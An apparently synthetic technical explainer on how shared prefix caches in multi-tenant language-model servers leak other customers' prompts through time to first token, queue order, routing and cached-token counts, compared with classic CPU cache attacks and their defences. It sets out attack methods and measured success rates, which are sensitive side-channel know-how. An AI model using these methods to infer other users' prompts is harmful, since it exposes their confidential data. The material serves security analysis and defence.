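# Shared Inference Caches as a Confidentiality Risk in Multi-Tenant AI Serving

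## How a model server reuses work across users

A model server is one or more computers that run a language model for many customers at once. Much of the text those customers send repeats text the server recently processed, such as instructions, a manual, or the earlier part of a conversation. Most servers therefore store the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text.

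Reusing stored results shortens the wait for an answer, and anyone who sends a prompt can time that wait. If tenants (customers who have no reason to trust one another) share these results, one tenant can sometimes infer from a fast reply that another recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This kind of leak is called a side channel, a way to learn secret data from a system's observable behaviour, such as its speed, rather than from its output.

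The attacker in this case is an ordinary customer who sends ordinary requests. The discussion below does not cover network eavesdropping, in which an outsider studies someone else's encrypted traffic, or attacks that induce hardware faults. Both are separate problems with their own defences.

### Prefill and decoding

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, numbers or even punctuation marks (DeepSeek, *Models & Pricing*), and providers bill by the token. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of answering a prompt. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first output token. In decoding, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. This delay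 includes all of prefill, so on a server that is not busy, a long prompt causes a long delay.

Inside the model, each layer turns every token's internal representation into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the token at position i with the keys of the tokens up to that position. The better a key fits, the more of the matching value goes into the result:

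output_i = a_i1 · v_1 + a_i2 · v_2 + … + a_ii · v_i

Here v_j is the value of token j. The weight a_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the length of a key. The weights for each position add up to one.

The model uses a token's query only once, but it needs the token's key and value again for every later token, so the server stores keys and values in the KV cache. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) note in *CacheSolidarity* that without this cache, the model would recompute the keys and values of the entire text at each decoding step.

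Wu and colleagues put the cache's size at roughly one megabyte per token, so a 10,000-token prompt would need about ten gigabytes. Newer designs need less. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the cache for its V4.1-Flash model takes a quarter of the GPU memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's cache took.

Until a few years ago, most serving software discarded the KV cache as soon as a request ended. *SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced a widely used open-source server of the same name, proposed keeping it so that later prompts with the same beginning could reuse it. A KV cache kept this way is called a prefix cache. The server reuses stored work for the start of a prompt on a cache hit and recomputes it on a cache miss.

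### Why the same beginning gives the same keys and values

The sum above stops at position i, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. This restriction defines decoder-only models, the type used in virtually all chat systems.

In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. The layer's output at position i mixes values from positions 1 to i, so it depends only on the first i tokens. The second layer computes its keys and values at position i from that output, so they also depend only on those tokens, and the same holds for every later layer. Two prompts that share their first 500 tokens therefore have the same first 500 keys and values in every layer, whatever comes afterwards.

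*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that an encoder-only model cannot reuse work on a shared beginning, because each token draws on all the others and a different ending changes the representation of the beginning. Reuse requires that tokens not draw on later ones, whatever the architecture is called. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as a "causal encoder–decoder", and it also has a reusable KV cache.

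The same reasoning explains why changing one early token prevents reuse of everything after it. If two prompts differ only at token 5, the keys and values from token 6 onwards also differ from the second layer upwards, even though the rest of the text is identical. Wu and colleagues give the example of "How do you do?", where the two occurrences of "do" have different keys and values because different words precede them. They also compare requests for translation. "Help me translate this sentence into English" and the same request for French share everything up to the name of the language. "Translate this sentence into English" has the same meaning as the first request but shares no reusable prefix with it, because their first tokens differ.

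This is why a timestamp at the top of a prompt defeats caching, and why OpenAI advises developers to move such material to the end. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order as tool definitions, then the system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's text), then the conversation, so a change to one tool definition invalidates the entire cached prompt.

Researchers have begun to loosen this rule. *Context Language Models* (2026) presents a patch to SGLang that also reuses cache entries for unchanged text after an edited passage. The patch keeps the relocated entries in slots private to one session, outside the shared store.

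A cache hit requires an exact match from the first token, so it shows that somebody sent that sequence and not merely something on the same topic. The same requirement protects a secret in the middle of a prompt from anyone who cannot reproduce all the text before it. The wording of the reply does not reveal whether there was a hit, since Anthropic states that the response is the same as it would be without caching.

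### Looking up a stored beginning

With thousands of stored prompts, a server needs an index to find the longest one that matches. Two designs are common.

vLLM, another widely used open-source server, cuts each prompt into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and gives every block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the hash of block n takes in the hash of the block before it:

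h_n = H(h_(n−1), tokens of block n, extra values)

Because of the chain, a match on block 3 means that blocks 1 and 2 also match. The extra values identify what the tokens don't, such as which image a prompt contains. They can also include a cache salt, which restricts reuse to requests with the same salt. vLLM stores only full blocks.

Take blocks of 16 tokens and a new prompt of 48 tokens, whose first 40 agree with a prompt already in the cache.

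| Block | Tokens | Agreement with the cached prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | all 16 | reused |
| 2 | 17–32 | all 16 | reused |
| 3 | 33–48 | first 8 only | computed again |

The server reuses two full blocks, or 32 tokens, and runs prefill on the other 16. Eight of those 16 also match stored tokens, but the server can't reuse them because each hash covers a whole block.

SGLang uses a radix tree instead. Each branch holds a run of tokens and their keys and values, and prompts with the same beginning share one path from the root. For a new request, the server follows the tree until the tokens diverge, reuses the keys and values along that path, and computes the rest. If the tokens diverge partway along a branch, the server splits the branch there. The original design matches prompts token by token, so in the example it would reuse all 40 tokens and compute 8.

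Commercial services tend to cache more coarsely. OpenAI, for its recent models, and Anthropic save a prefix only at breakpoints, which are positions that the developer marks or the service picks, such as the end of a message. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* describes a scheme in which a hit requires a match with a complete stored unit. If one request consists of a passage A followed by B, and the next of A followed by C, the second request misses. The system then detects the shared passage A and stores it as a separate unit, so that a third request beginning with A can hit.

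Memory fills up quickly, and both open-source servers then discard the cache entries that have gone unused the longest. They keep entries that a running request needs, and they discard the end of a prompt before its beginning, so an opening that many prompts share tends to stay cached longer than the individual questions that followed it.

A cached entry usually sits on one machine, so reuse also depends on which machine receives the request. OpenAI chooses the machine partly by a hash of the prompt's first tokens and partly by current load. Traffic above about 15 requests a minute can spill over to machines that do not hold the entry, so even an identical prompt can miss the cache.

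### Why providers cache, and for how long

Each cache hit lets the provider skip some prefill, which frees the hardware for other requests. SGLang reached up to 6.4 times the throughput of the systems its developers compared it with, though part of that gain came from other features. Customers get faster responses and lower prices. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured both benefits over 500 sessions of AI agents with 10,000-token system prompts, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching cut cost by 41% to 80% and time to first token by 13% to 31%.

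Agents benefit most from caching because they resend their whole history at every step. DeepSeek says that charges for cache hits often make up a large share of an agent's cost.

The terms below come from the providers' own documentation in late 2026, with prices expressed as multiples of the ordinary price of an input token. The Google Cloud row covers the caching that is on by default. The DeepSeek price comes from a list of early September 2026, just before DeepSeek introduced a new model and new prices.

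| Provider | Reading cached input | Storing it | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | 0.1×; 0.05× on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 1.25× or 2.5× | at least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Anthropic | 0.1× on most models; 0.05× on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; 0.025× on Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | 1.25× or 2× | 5 minutes, renewed by each use, or 1 hour |
| Google Cloud | 0.1× | 1× | at most 24 hours, usually less |
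| DeepSeek | about 0.03× | no separate charge | a few hours to a few days after last use |

Discounts on cached input are large enough to affect how developers write prompts. On Claude Fable 5.2, a million tokens of ordinary input cost $8, and a million cached tokens cost 20 cents. OpenAI gives the example of ten requests with the same prefix. One cache write at 1.25 times the ordinary input price and nine reads at 0.1 times add up to 2.15 times the price of processing the prefix once, compared with ten times without a cache. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a five-minute cache entry pays for itself after one read.

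Short prompts often leave no cache entry for an outsider to detect. OpenAI's newer models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, Anthropic's newest models require 512, and Google's Gemini models require 2,048 or 4,096. The 48-token prompt in the example would fall below all of these minimums. OpenAI also warns that its cache lifetimes determine who gets the cheaper rate, and do not guarantee that the server reuses stored data or answers faster. An outsider billed for a cache hit therefore may not see a faster reply.

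A cache can save work without being shared between customers. Each new turn in a conversation can reuse the cached work from earlier turns, and OpenAI mentions one agent deployment in which over 90% of input tokens came from the cache. Sharing between customers adds cache hits when many people use the same application, with the same system prompt, or ask about the same public document. How many it adds depends heavily on the traffic. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work on collections of real prompts, in which 9% to 60% of requests shared a beginning with another request from the same user, and up to 30% with a request from a different user.

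### Three levels of sharing

A cache domain is the set of requests that may reuse one another's cache entries. Gu and colleagues distinguish three sizes of domain. They use "user" for one person with a login and "organization" for a group of users who share billing and administration.

With per-user caching, a prompt can reuse only cached work from the same user's earlier prompts, so the cache does not leak information between users.

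With per-organization caching, all members of an organization share a cache. They have to trust one another not to probe it for each other's prompts, which matters if some of them hold information that the rest should not have. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive with sensitive business data, but they consider the risk slight because the organization's owner decides who is a member.

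With global caching, any customer's request can hit a cache entry that another customer created. Each customer therefore has to trust everyone who can open an account, but has no say in who can.

At all three levels, users also have to trust the provider, which handles their prompts in any case. According to their current documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud do not share caches globally, and some services limit sharing to groups smaller than an organization.

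However, these boundaries follow accounts, and one account can cover many people or companies. When a business serves thousands of customers through a single account, they all share one organization's cache. Google Cloud tells operators of such services to align cache boundaries with their end users' permissions. Otherwise, per-organization caching exposes those users to one another as much as global caching would.

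## What earlier shared caches leaked, and how they were fixed

Shared caches leaked secrets long before model servers existed. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) traces back to 1992 the idea that one program could signal to another through a processor's cache. Researchers later showed that a program could also use the cache to get information from a victim program that was not deliberately sending any.

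### Two ways to spy through a processor's cache

A processor cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data from the larger and slower main memory. Tromer and colleagues put a read from the nearest cache at about 0.3 nanoseconds and a read from main memory at 50 to 150. Data enters the cache in lines, usually of 64 bytes. Each line can go only into one group of slots, called a set, which depends on the line's address in memory:

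set = ⌊address / line size⌋ mod (number of sets)

When a set is full, a new line pushes out an old one. Processors have several levels of cache, and the cores of one chip usually share the last and largest level. Programs from different customers of a cloud service can therefore use the same cache at the same time. The operating system stops them from reading each other's data, but each program can time its own reads, and those times depend on what the others have been doing.

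Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, exploited memory that two programs share. Operating systems save space by keeping one copy of a program file that several users run. Some hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer, also merge any memory pages with identical contents. The attacker removes a line of shared memory from the cache, waits, and reads the line again. A fast read means somebody else used the line in the meantime. On one test computer, reads from the nearest cache took 44 processor cycles, and over 98% of reads from main memory took 270 to 290.

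The shared memory held only the code of GnuPG, a free encryption program that anyone can download, but the order in which the victim ran that code depended on its secret key. To sign a message with an RSA key, GnuPG squared a number for each bit of the key, and also multiplied when the bit was 1. Yarom and Falkner watched the cache lines that held the code for squaring and multiplying. From a single signature, they recovered on average 98.7% of the key's bits when the attacker and victim ran under the same operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. They concluded that two signatures would be enough for the whole key. The attacker and victim had to be on the same physical processor, and the machines were otherwise idle. Several copies of GnuPG running at once would have hidden one another's activity.

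Prime+Probe does not need shared memory, only competition for space. The attacker fills a set with its own data, lets the victim run, and times how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means that the victim used something in the same set and pushed the attacker's data out. Tromer and colleagues aimed the attack at AES, a standard encryption method whose fast implementations look up values in tables. In the first round of encryption, the position of each lookup is

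x_i = p_i ⊕ k_i

Here p_i is byte i of the text, k_i is byte i of the key, and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. Anyone who knows the text and learns the position can work out the key byte. A cache line typically holds 16 of a table's 256 entries, so the attacker learns only half of the position's eight bits and needs later rounds for the rest. The attack recovered the full key of an encrypted disk in Linux with 800 writes, 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of analysis.

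In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (2015), Liu, Yarom and colleagues used Prime+Probe on the cache that all cores share to recover keys for ElGamal, another encryption method, from a separate virtual machine. The attack took 12 minutes of measurement on a desktop computer and 27 on a server, plus about ten minutes of manual work by an expert.

Most such experiments took place on quiet machines that the researchers controlled, so it was unclear whether the attacks would work in a busy cloud. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) showed that they could in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, using new techniques for coping with noise. On a commercial service, they recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a one-time secret used in a digital signature, in 19 seconds on average. Processor makers have not closed the channel since.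 Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, write that an old design problem still prevents wide use of the strictest defence.

### How VMware and Chrome stopped sharing identical content

VMware's ESXi hypervisor used to merge identical memory pages across virtual machines, the kind of sharing Flush+Reload needs. In October 2014, VMware released patches that added an optional salt but left sharing between machines on. Updates between December 2014 and February 2015 turned it off by default.

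VMware's *Additional Transparent Page Sharing management capabilities and new default settings* explains that ESXi merges two memory pages only if both their contents and their salts match. Each virtual machine has its own salt by default, so ESXi merges duplicates within a machine but not across machines. An administrator can give the same salt to a group of machines that trust one another. Cache salts in model servers follow the same principle.

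VMware presented its decision to disallow page sharing between virtual machines as a precaution. *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* describes the real-world risk as very small, because the published attacks relied on tightly controlled conditions and a non-standard configuration. It gives no measurements of the change's effect on performance, but warns of slowdowns on hosts where the memory allocated to virtual machines exceeded the physical memory. Hosts of virtual desktops might also fit fewer machines.

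Ending memory sharing between customers' virtual machines stopped Flush+Reload between them, but not Prime+Probe. When Liu and colleagues published their Prime+Probe attack, they knew of no cloud provider that still shared memory this way. Their attack worked because the virtual machines still shared a processor cache.

Web browsers had a similar problem. Chrome kept one cache of downloaded files for all the sites a user visited. Its developers wrote in *Intent to Implement* that a site could request another site's file and find out whether the browser already had it. According to Packet Storm's *Chrome changes how its cache system works to improve privacy*, a site could use this to tell whether the user had visited a particular other site. It could also test whether a phrase appeared in the user's search results on another service, by checking whether the browser had stored the image that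 the service shows when a search finds nothing.

Chrome 86, released in October 2020, began caching files separately for each site the user visits, so a file cached on one site no longer loads faster on another. Safari already isolated its cache, according to gHacks' *Google is changing Chrome's caching to prevent snooping and improve security*.

Splitting the cache had little effect on performance. Google reports about 3.6% more cache misses and about 4% more data loaded from the network, while the time until a page first shows content changed by about 0.3%. An early experiment suggests that the effect was small because most cache reuse happened within a single site. Chrome loaded 39.1% of its bytes from the cache before the split and 37.8% after it, or about 97% as much. A split could reduce reuse more on model servers where different users' prompts often begin the same way.

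Chrome's developers have since tightened the split in one respect and loosened it in another. Williams (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, extended the cache key to record whether a page load came from a different site, because the original split still allowed some leaks through such loads. Chromium's *Cache sharing for extremely-pervasive resources* describes returning a selected list of very widely used files to shared storage. The plan's announcement, *Intent to ship*, excludes JavaScript libraries where each site's owner picks a version. This exclusion makes sense because an unusual version in the cache could suggest that the user visited one of a few sites, while a file that nearly every site uses reveals little about where the user has been.

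### What each remedy missed

Programmers can remove the leak at its source by writing software whose memory accesses do not depend on the secret, but this is difficult to get right. After the Flush+Reload attack, GnuPG's developers made the program multiply for every bit of the key and discard the results it did not need. Yarom and Falkner warned that the program's data reads still depended on the key, which left it open to Prime+Probe. Liu and colleagues later attacked the latest version at the time, which used a different method with a table of precomputed numbers, and recovered the key from the order in which the program read the table's entries.

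The method also slows software down. Replacing AES's tables with plain logical operations makes encryption more than ten times slower, though Tromer and colleagues note that implementations that encrypt many blocks in parallel avoid most of the slowdown. Yarom and Falkner consider the overhead unreasonable for most software outside cryptography.

Another approach is to make every encryption take as long as the slowest one, so that its duration reveals nothing about the cache. This slows encryption for all users, and it does not stop Prime+Probe, in which the attacker times its own reads rather than the victim's encryption.

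Adding random delays has less overhead but also gives less protection. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so an attacker who faces ten times the noise needs about a hundred times as many measurements. This was a weak defence against attacks that took milliseconds. Making the processor's clock less precise has the same weakness, and it also disrupts legitimate programs that need accurate time.

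Randomized caches scramble the link between a line's address and its set, so an attacker cannot easily find data that competes with the victim's for space. Ramkrishnan and colleagues describe the attacker's search as exponentially harder, but the protection is still probabilistic. Randomization also does not stop attacks that measure only how much of the cache other programs occupy. MIRAGE, one of the stronger designs, needs 19.3% more cache storage.

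Partitioning gives each tenant its own slots, which removes the competition that Prime+Probe needs. If each partition keeps its own copy of shared data, partitioning also defeats Flush+Reload. The slowdown depends heavily on the program. In Ramkrishnan and colleagues' simulations of programs running alone, strict partitioning reduced speed by about 20% on average. Eleven of the 20 programs lost less than 1%, while one lost 60% because its data no longer fit in its partition. When demanding and undemanding programs ran side by side, throughput rose by 0.5% to 4.4%, because the demanding programs could no longer push out all the other programs' data.

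Strict partitioning still leaks information when two tenants write to the same data, such as a lock that tells one program to wait for another. Each partition holds its own copy, and the processor has to keep the copies in agreement. The resulting traffic causes a delay that the other tenant can observe. Ramkrishnan and colleagues set out to solve this problem.

The design separates a cache's data from its tags, the records of which addresses the cache holds. Each tenant has a private set of tags, but all tags point into one shared pool of data. When a tenant requests a line that is missing from its own tags, the hardware checks the other tenants' tags. If it finds the line, it adds a tag for the new tenant and reuses the existing copy. It then holds back the reply for as long as a read from main memory would have taken, so the tenant cannot tell whether another tenant had the line. The tenant's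 later reads of that line are fast.

The simulated attacker's average read times, in processor cycles, show the effect:

| Cache design | Prime+Probe, victim inactive | Prime+Probe, victim active | Flush+Reload, victim inactive | Flush+Reload, victim active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared cache | 4 | 52.4 | 200 | 119 |
| Private tags, shared data | 4 | 4 | 200 | 200 |

The design needs 2.8% more cache storage than an ordinary cache and runs about as fast as strict partitioning, so programs running alone still lose roughly 20% of their speed. For data that several tenants write to, the system can either accept a gap of about 49 cycles or close it and lose 12% to 23% of speed in stress tests. These results all come from a simulator because nobody has built the chip yet.

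The idea applies to other caches because sharing reduces duplicated storage and speeds up replies, and only the speedup leaks information. A model server could reuse another tenant's stored work and delay the first token to hide the speedup.

### How far the comparison with prefix caches holds

Reusing another tenant's prefix corresponds to Flush+Reload, because two parties refer to the same stored content and one party's use of it speeds up the other's request. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites Flush+Reload as a forerunner of the attacks on model servers. Prime+Probe also has a counterpart, because tenants who share a memory pool compete for space even when a salt stops them from reusing each other's cached entries.

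Competition for cache space should reveal much less in a model server than in a processor. In a processor, the memory address determines which set a line goes in, so an attacker whose line is evicted learns something about which address the victim used. vLLM and SGLang evict the least recently used entries, regardless of the new prompt's content. An attacker whose entry is evicted therefore learns mainly how much traffic other tenants are sending, and almost nothing about its content.

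Unlike a processor cache, a shared inference cache does not have to keep copies of its data in agreement. The keys and values for a given sequence of tokens never change, so tenants do not write to each other's entries.

In the attacks on GnuPG and AES, attackers observed how public code and tables were used, then had to calculate the key from that pattern. A prefix cache stores content derived from the private text itself, so a hit needs no such decoding. But the attacker has to supply that text from its first token to test for it, whereas a processor cache attacker can monitor a cache line from the middle of a program without touching the lines before it.

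Prefix caches create far larger timing gaps than processor caches do. Addagada tested a model with seven billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU. The time to first token was 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with a stored prefix of 2,119 tokens. That difference of 117 milliseconds is roughly a million times the delay from a processor cache miss. With a prefix of 1,447 tokens, the difference was about 65 milliseconds.

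These figures come from the server's counters. A customer measures the same gap over a network, where other people's traffic adds delays, so Gu and colleagues treat the time to first token as a random variable. But an attacker can probe a prefix cache just by sending requests that reach the right server and fall in the same cache domain, whereas Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe require running a program on the victim's processor.

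With so much noise, an attacker would like to average repeated measurements, as attackers of processor caches did. Both classic attacks allow this because Flush+Reload removes the line before each new reading, and Prime+Probe refills the set as it reads the data back. But a probe sent to a model server leaves its own entry in the cache. If the attacker sends the same text again, it may hit that entry, and the fast reply is then not evidence about the victim. Processors have an instruction that removes a chosen entry, but an ordinary customer of a model server has no equivalent.

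The same effect can mislead researchers. To measure cache misses, Gu and colleagues used new random prompts that could not match any of their earlier ones. Addagada warns that if the server answers a supposedly uncached request from its cache, the test shows no timing gap, which looks like evidence that there is no leak. Addagada therefore accepted only runs in which the server's records showed a hit rate below 5% for the uncached requests. The observed rate was 0.7%. An attacker cannot see those records and must judge from the reply time alone.

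## How a cache hit becomes visible to another user

Reply time is the best-known sign of a cache hit. A hit can also change the order in which a server answers waiting requests, which machine handles a request, and how quickly other requests finish. Many services report how many input tokens came from the cache, or charge less for them.

### The request's own time to first token

A model server works in steps. In each step it runs the model once on text from several requests, up to a fixed number of tokens, so a long prompt takes several steps. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, use this to split the time to first token of a request x into three parts:

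T_x = g_x + (r_x + sum of d_k over the steps in W_x) + (sum of d_k over the steps in E_x)

The first part, g_x, is the time the request spends in the network and in the provider's front end, which chooses a machine for it. Sun and Xiao call this gateway time, but the term does not refer to outside companies that resell access to models. The first bracket is queueing time, where r_x is the time left in the current step when the request arrives, and W_x contains the steps that run before the server reaches the request. The second bracket is execution time, where E_x contains the steps from the first that includes part of the prompt to the one that produces the first token. The duration of each step, d_k, depends on everything in the batch, including other customers' text.

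A hit shortens execution time because the server skips processing the stored part of the prompt. It doesn't directly affect gateway time, and it changes queueing time only if it moves the request to a different place in the queue or to a different machine.

The machines in these experiments processed up to 2,048 tokens per step. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that a full step took about 156 milliseconds on the same type of GPU with the same model. A hit on 7,168 tokens removes three and a half steps, or a little over half a second. A hit on 2,048 tokens removes one step, which is easy to miss when the wait in the queue varies by as much.

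To express how much one reading reveals, *Isonomy* defines a single-probe advantage, ε. Suppose a hit and a miss are equally likely, and the attacker sees only one time to first token. The attacker then guesses correctly with probability at most

(1 + ε) / 2

An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the attacker is always right. On unprotected clusters of two, four and eight machines under varying load, hits on 7,168 tokens gave an advantage of 0.17 to 0.22, so the attacker would be right 58.5% to 61% of the time. Hits on 2,048 tokens were barely distinguishable from noise.

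Much of the uncertainty came from changes in load. After Sun and Xiao corrected for load, the advantage for the longer hits rose to between 0.41 and 0.49, or 70% to 75% correct guesses. Combining 32 independent readings raised the advantage above 0.9, but each reading used a different secret text. An attacker targeting one particular prompt cannot collect independent readings this way, because the first probe stores the text in the cache. Sending several probes almost simultaneously did not avoid this problem.

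### Queue order and routing

Some schedulers move a request up the queue when it hits the cache. Wu and colleagues studied a version of SGLang that, by default, served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first. If the cache held "Imagine you are an IT expert", a request beginning "Imagine you are an IT specialist" would overtake one beginning "Imagine you are an actor".

A cache hit can change the order of replies only when requests are waiting and the scheduler favors those with longer cache matches. One extra matching token can then be enough to move a request ahead, even though it saves almost no computing time. An observer can detect the match from the order of the replies, without measuring a difference of a few milliseconds. The main open-source servers, including recent versions of SGLang, now serve requests in order of arrival by default.

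Many large services send a request to a machine that has already cached its prefix, unless that machine is too busy. Hits and misses can therefore wait in different queues, so they can differ in queueing time as well as execution time.

In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao isolated the effect of routing with a test design that hid only the time a hit saved on each machine. When a second machine had just returned to service with an almost empty queue, one probe gave an advantage of 0.39, or about 70% correct guesses. A hit went to the busy machine that held the prefix, while a miss could go to the idle one. Just before the second machine returned, when every probe had to use the first, the advantage was 0.06. Routing can therefore make a hit slower than a miss, so a test that checks only for unusually fast replies could overlook it.

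### The delay of other requests

A busy server starts the next step as soon as the last one ends, so if a cache hit removes work from the queue, every request behind it moves forward. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao show that each of those requests gains the full time saved, not a share of it. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens let all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Replies already in progress also sped up.

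A customer with other requests in the same queue could therefore detect the hit from requests that do not contain the guessed text. The researchers tested this with recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, at loads of a quarter and half of one machine's capacity. For a stored text of 1,024 tokens, the probe's time to first token gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. In one run, the median time differed by at most 16 milliseconds between hits and misses, while random variation was 43 to 91 milliseconds. The timing of the other requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98. Delaying only the reply to the request that hit would not hide the hit's effect on those other requests.

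The method works only if the attacker's requests share a machine and a queue and little other traffic arrives among them. It tests only whether a known text is in the cache. With four machines and routing that favoured stored prefixes, the advantage for 1,024 tokens fell to between 0.60 and 0.71. When routing ignored the cache, a single probe gave an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached a machine without the entry. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao report that their tests on three commercial services found no measurable effect of one request's work on other requests.

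*Where the Savings Go* also lists two less direct traces of a hit. The hit leaves more memory free, so other entries may stay in the cache longer. A GPU that has been idle may also run its next steps slightly faster.

### Token counts and prices

A user does not need to measure response times if the response includes the number of tokens read from the cache. This count comes from the service's own records, so a slow network or a long queue does not change it, and one probe is enough.

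Developers need cached-token counts to check their bills and to see whether caching works. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic's interface separates tokens read from the cache, tokens newly stored and other input. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) mention that prices, response headers and usage quotas can also reveal a hit. They relied mainly on the token count, so they did not have to classify noisy response times.

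Removing the count would not help if the price still depended on it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) calculates the expected cost of a request as

C = (n_in − n_cached) · p_in + n_cached · p_cached + n_out · p_out

Here n_in, n_cached and n_out are the numbers of input, cached and output tokens, and each p is the matching price per token. A customer who knows everything else can solve for the missing count:

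n_cached = (n_in · p_in + n_out · p_out − C) / (p_in − p_cached)

If ordinary input tokens cost $8 per million, a prompt of 10,000 tokens costs 8 cents without a cache hit. If cached tokens cost 20 cents per million, an input bill of 4.1 cents, ignoring any storage charge, means that exactly 5,000 tokens came from the cache.

Researchers have repeatedly found cache hits in the counts that they could not detect from response times. When Gu and colleagues tested DeepSeek in autumn 2024, the counts confirmed that a user's repeated prompts hit the cache, but response times showed no significant difference. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports a similar result from late 2025, based on 250 pairs of requests sent to OpenAI from one account. The counts showed that caching worked, but misses took 0.825 seconds on average and hits 0.784, a difference that was not statistically significant.

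At Groq, another provider, hits took longer than misses, averaging 0.766 seconds against 0.460. Fahey does not explain this, though routing to a busier machine could cause it. Fireworks, the third provider, reported no counts in the direct tests, and only timing revealed its cache.

The unprotected clusters in *Isonomy* allow a comparison of cached-token counts and timing on the same requests. Of 3,161 probes that repeated another user's prefix, 2,758 (87%) reported cached tokens. If misses never report any, a guess based on the count is right about 94% of the time. A guess based on timing was right at most 61% of the time, even for the longer prefix.

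A positive count does not reveal which customer in the cache domain sent the text. Sun and colleagues warn that a zero is harder to interpret. It can mean that the caches are separate, that the entry has expired, that the request reached another machine, or that the server never stored the text. Some services also report counts in coarse units, so a match that is one token longer may not change the count.

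### What makes the timing signal stronger or weaker

Pennas and colleagues measured hits and misses on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the two sets of response times by their overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(f_hit(t), f_miss(t)) dt

Here f_hit and f_miss are the probability densities of the time to first token after a hit and after a miss. If they overlap completely, an attacker learns nothing from timing. The best possible single-probe advantage is one minus the overlap, so an 80% overlap gives an advantage of 0.2 and 60% correct guesses.

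At one request per second, the time gap between cache hits and misses became noticeable above a certain prefix length and grew as the prefix got longer. Larger models had larger gaps, which appeared at shorter prefix lengths. The smallest model had a negligible gap because it could recompute the missing text almost immediately. Faster hardware also shrinks the gap. A seven-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap on an H100 GPU than on the older A100 because misses took less time.

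Unlike longer prefixes, heavier load narrowed the timing gap between hits and misses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and prefixes of up to 500 tokens, the two became nearly indistinguishable as requests arrived more often. Queueing and batching then accounted for most of the wait, and the time saved by the cache was small by comparison. The same happened with the other models and on both types of GPU.

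A busy server hides short prefixes better than long ones. In *Where the Savings Go*, the probe's own timing gave an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97 for 4,096-token prefixes at loads up to half of capacity, but revealed little about 1,024-token prefixes. An operator could not rely on load to protect long documents, especially since traffic drops at some hours.

Under favourable conditions, an eight-token prefix can be enough to distinguish cache hits from misses almost perfectly by timing. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, a security advisory from May 2025, reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.571 for a one-token prefix and 0.99 for eight tokens. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, so 0.5 is chance.

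The test used a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on a single A100, so each skipped token saved a relatively large amount of time. The testers also set the cache's block size to two tokens. With vLLM's usual blocks of 16, an eight-token match would not produce a hit. The advisory does not give the number of measurements in the test. It lists vLLM 0.9.0 as the fixed version, but the fix was an optional cache salt, so operators still have to choose to separate users' cache entries.

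Gu and colleagues varied prompt length on commercial services running 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They measured average precision, which summarizes how reliably a classifier identifies hits at different levels of strictness. With equal numbers of hits and misses, chance is about 0.5. Average precision was high and fairly stable for prompts above roughly 1,000 tokens, then fell to chance as prompts became shorter. It also fell to chance when they kept prompts at 1,000 tokens and shortened the matching part.

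They found no clear relationship with model size when they compared Llama models at Fireworks, unlike Pennas and colleagues. The two results may not conflict, because Pennas and colleagues ran most of their models on the same GPU, whereas a commercial provider can give a larger model more or faster hardware. That would offset some of the extra delay from recomputing the prompt.

### Why laboratory and remote figures differ

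In a laboratory, researchers can keep the queue empty, send one request at a time and choose the hardware. Queueing time is then close to zero, and nearly all the variation in time to first token comes from execution. On a commercial service, an outsider can measure only the sum of all three parts, and other customers' traffic changes from one request to the next.

More than half of the services that Gu and colleagues tested returned the server's own processing time, often in undocumented response headers. Using those times instead of the client's clock barely changed average precision for most services. It rose from 0.77 to 0.79 at Fireworks and from 0.79 to 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Most of the timing noise must therefore have come from inside the services rather than from the network.

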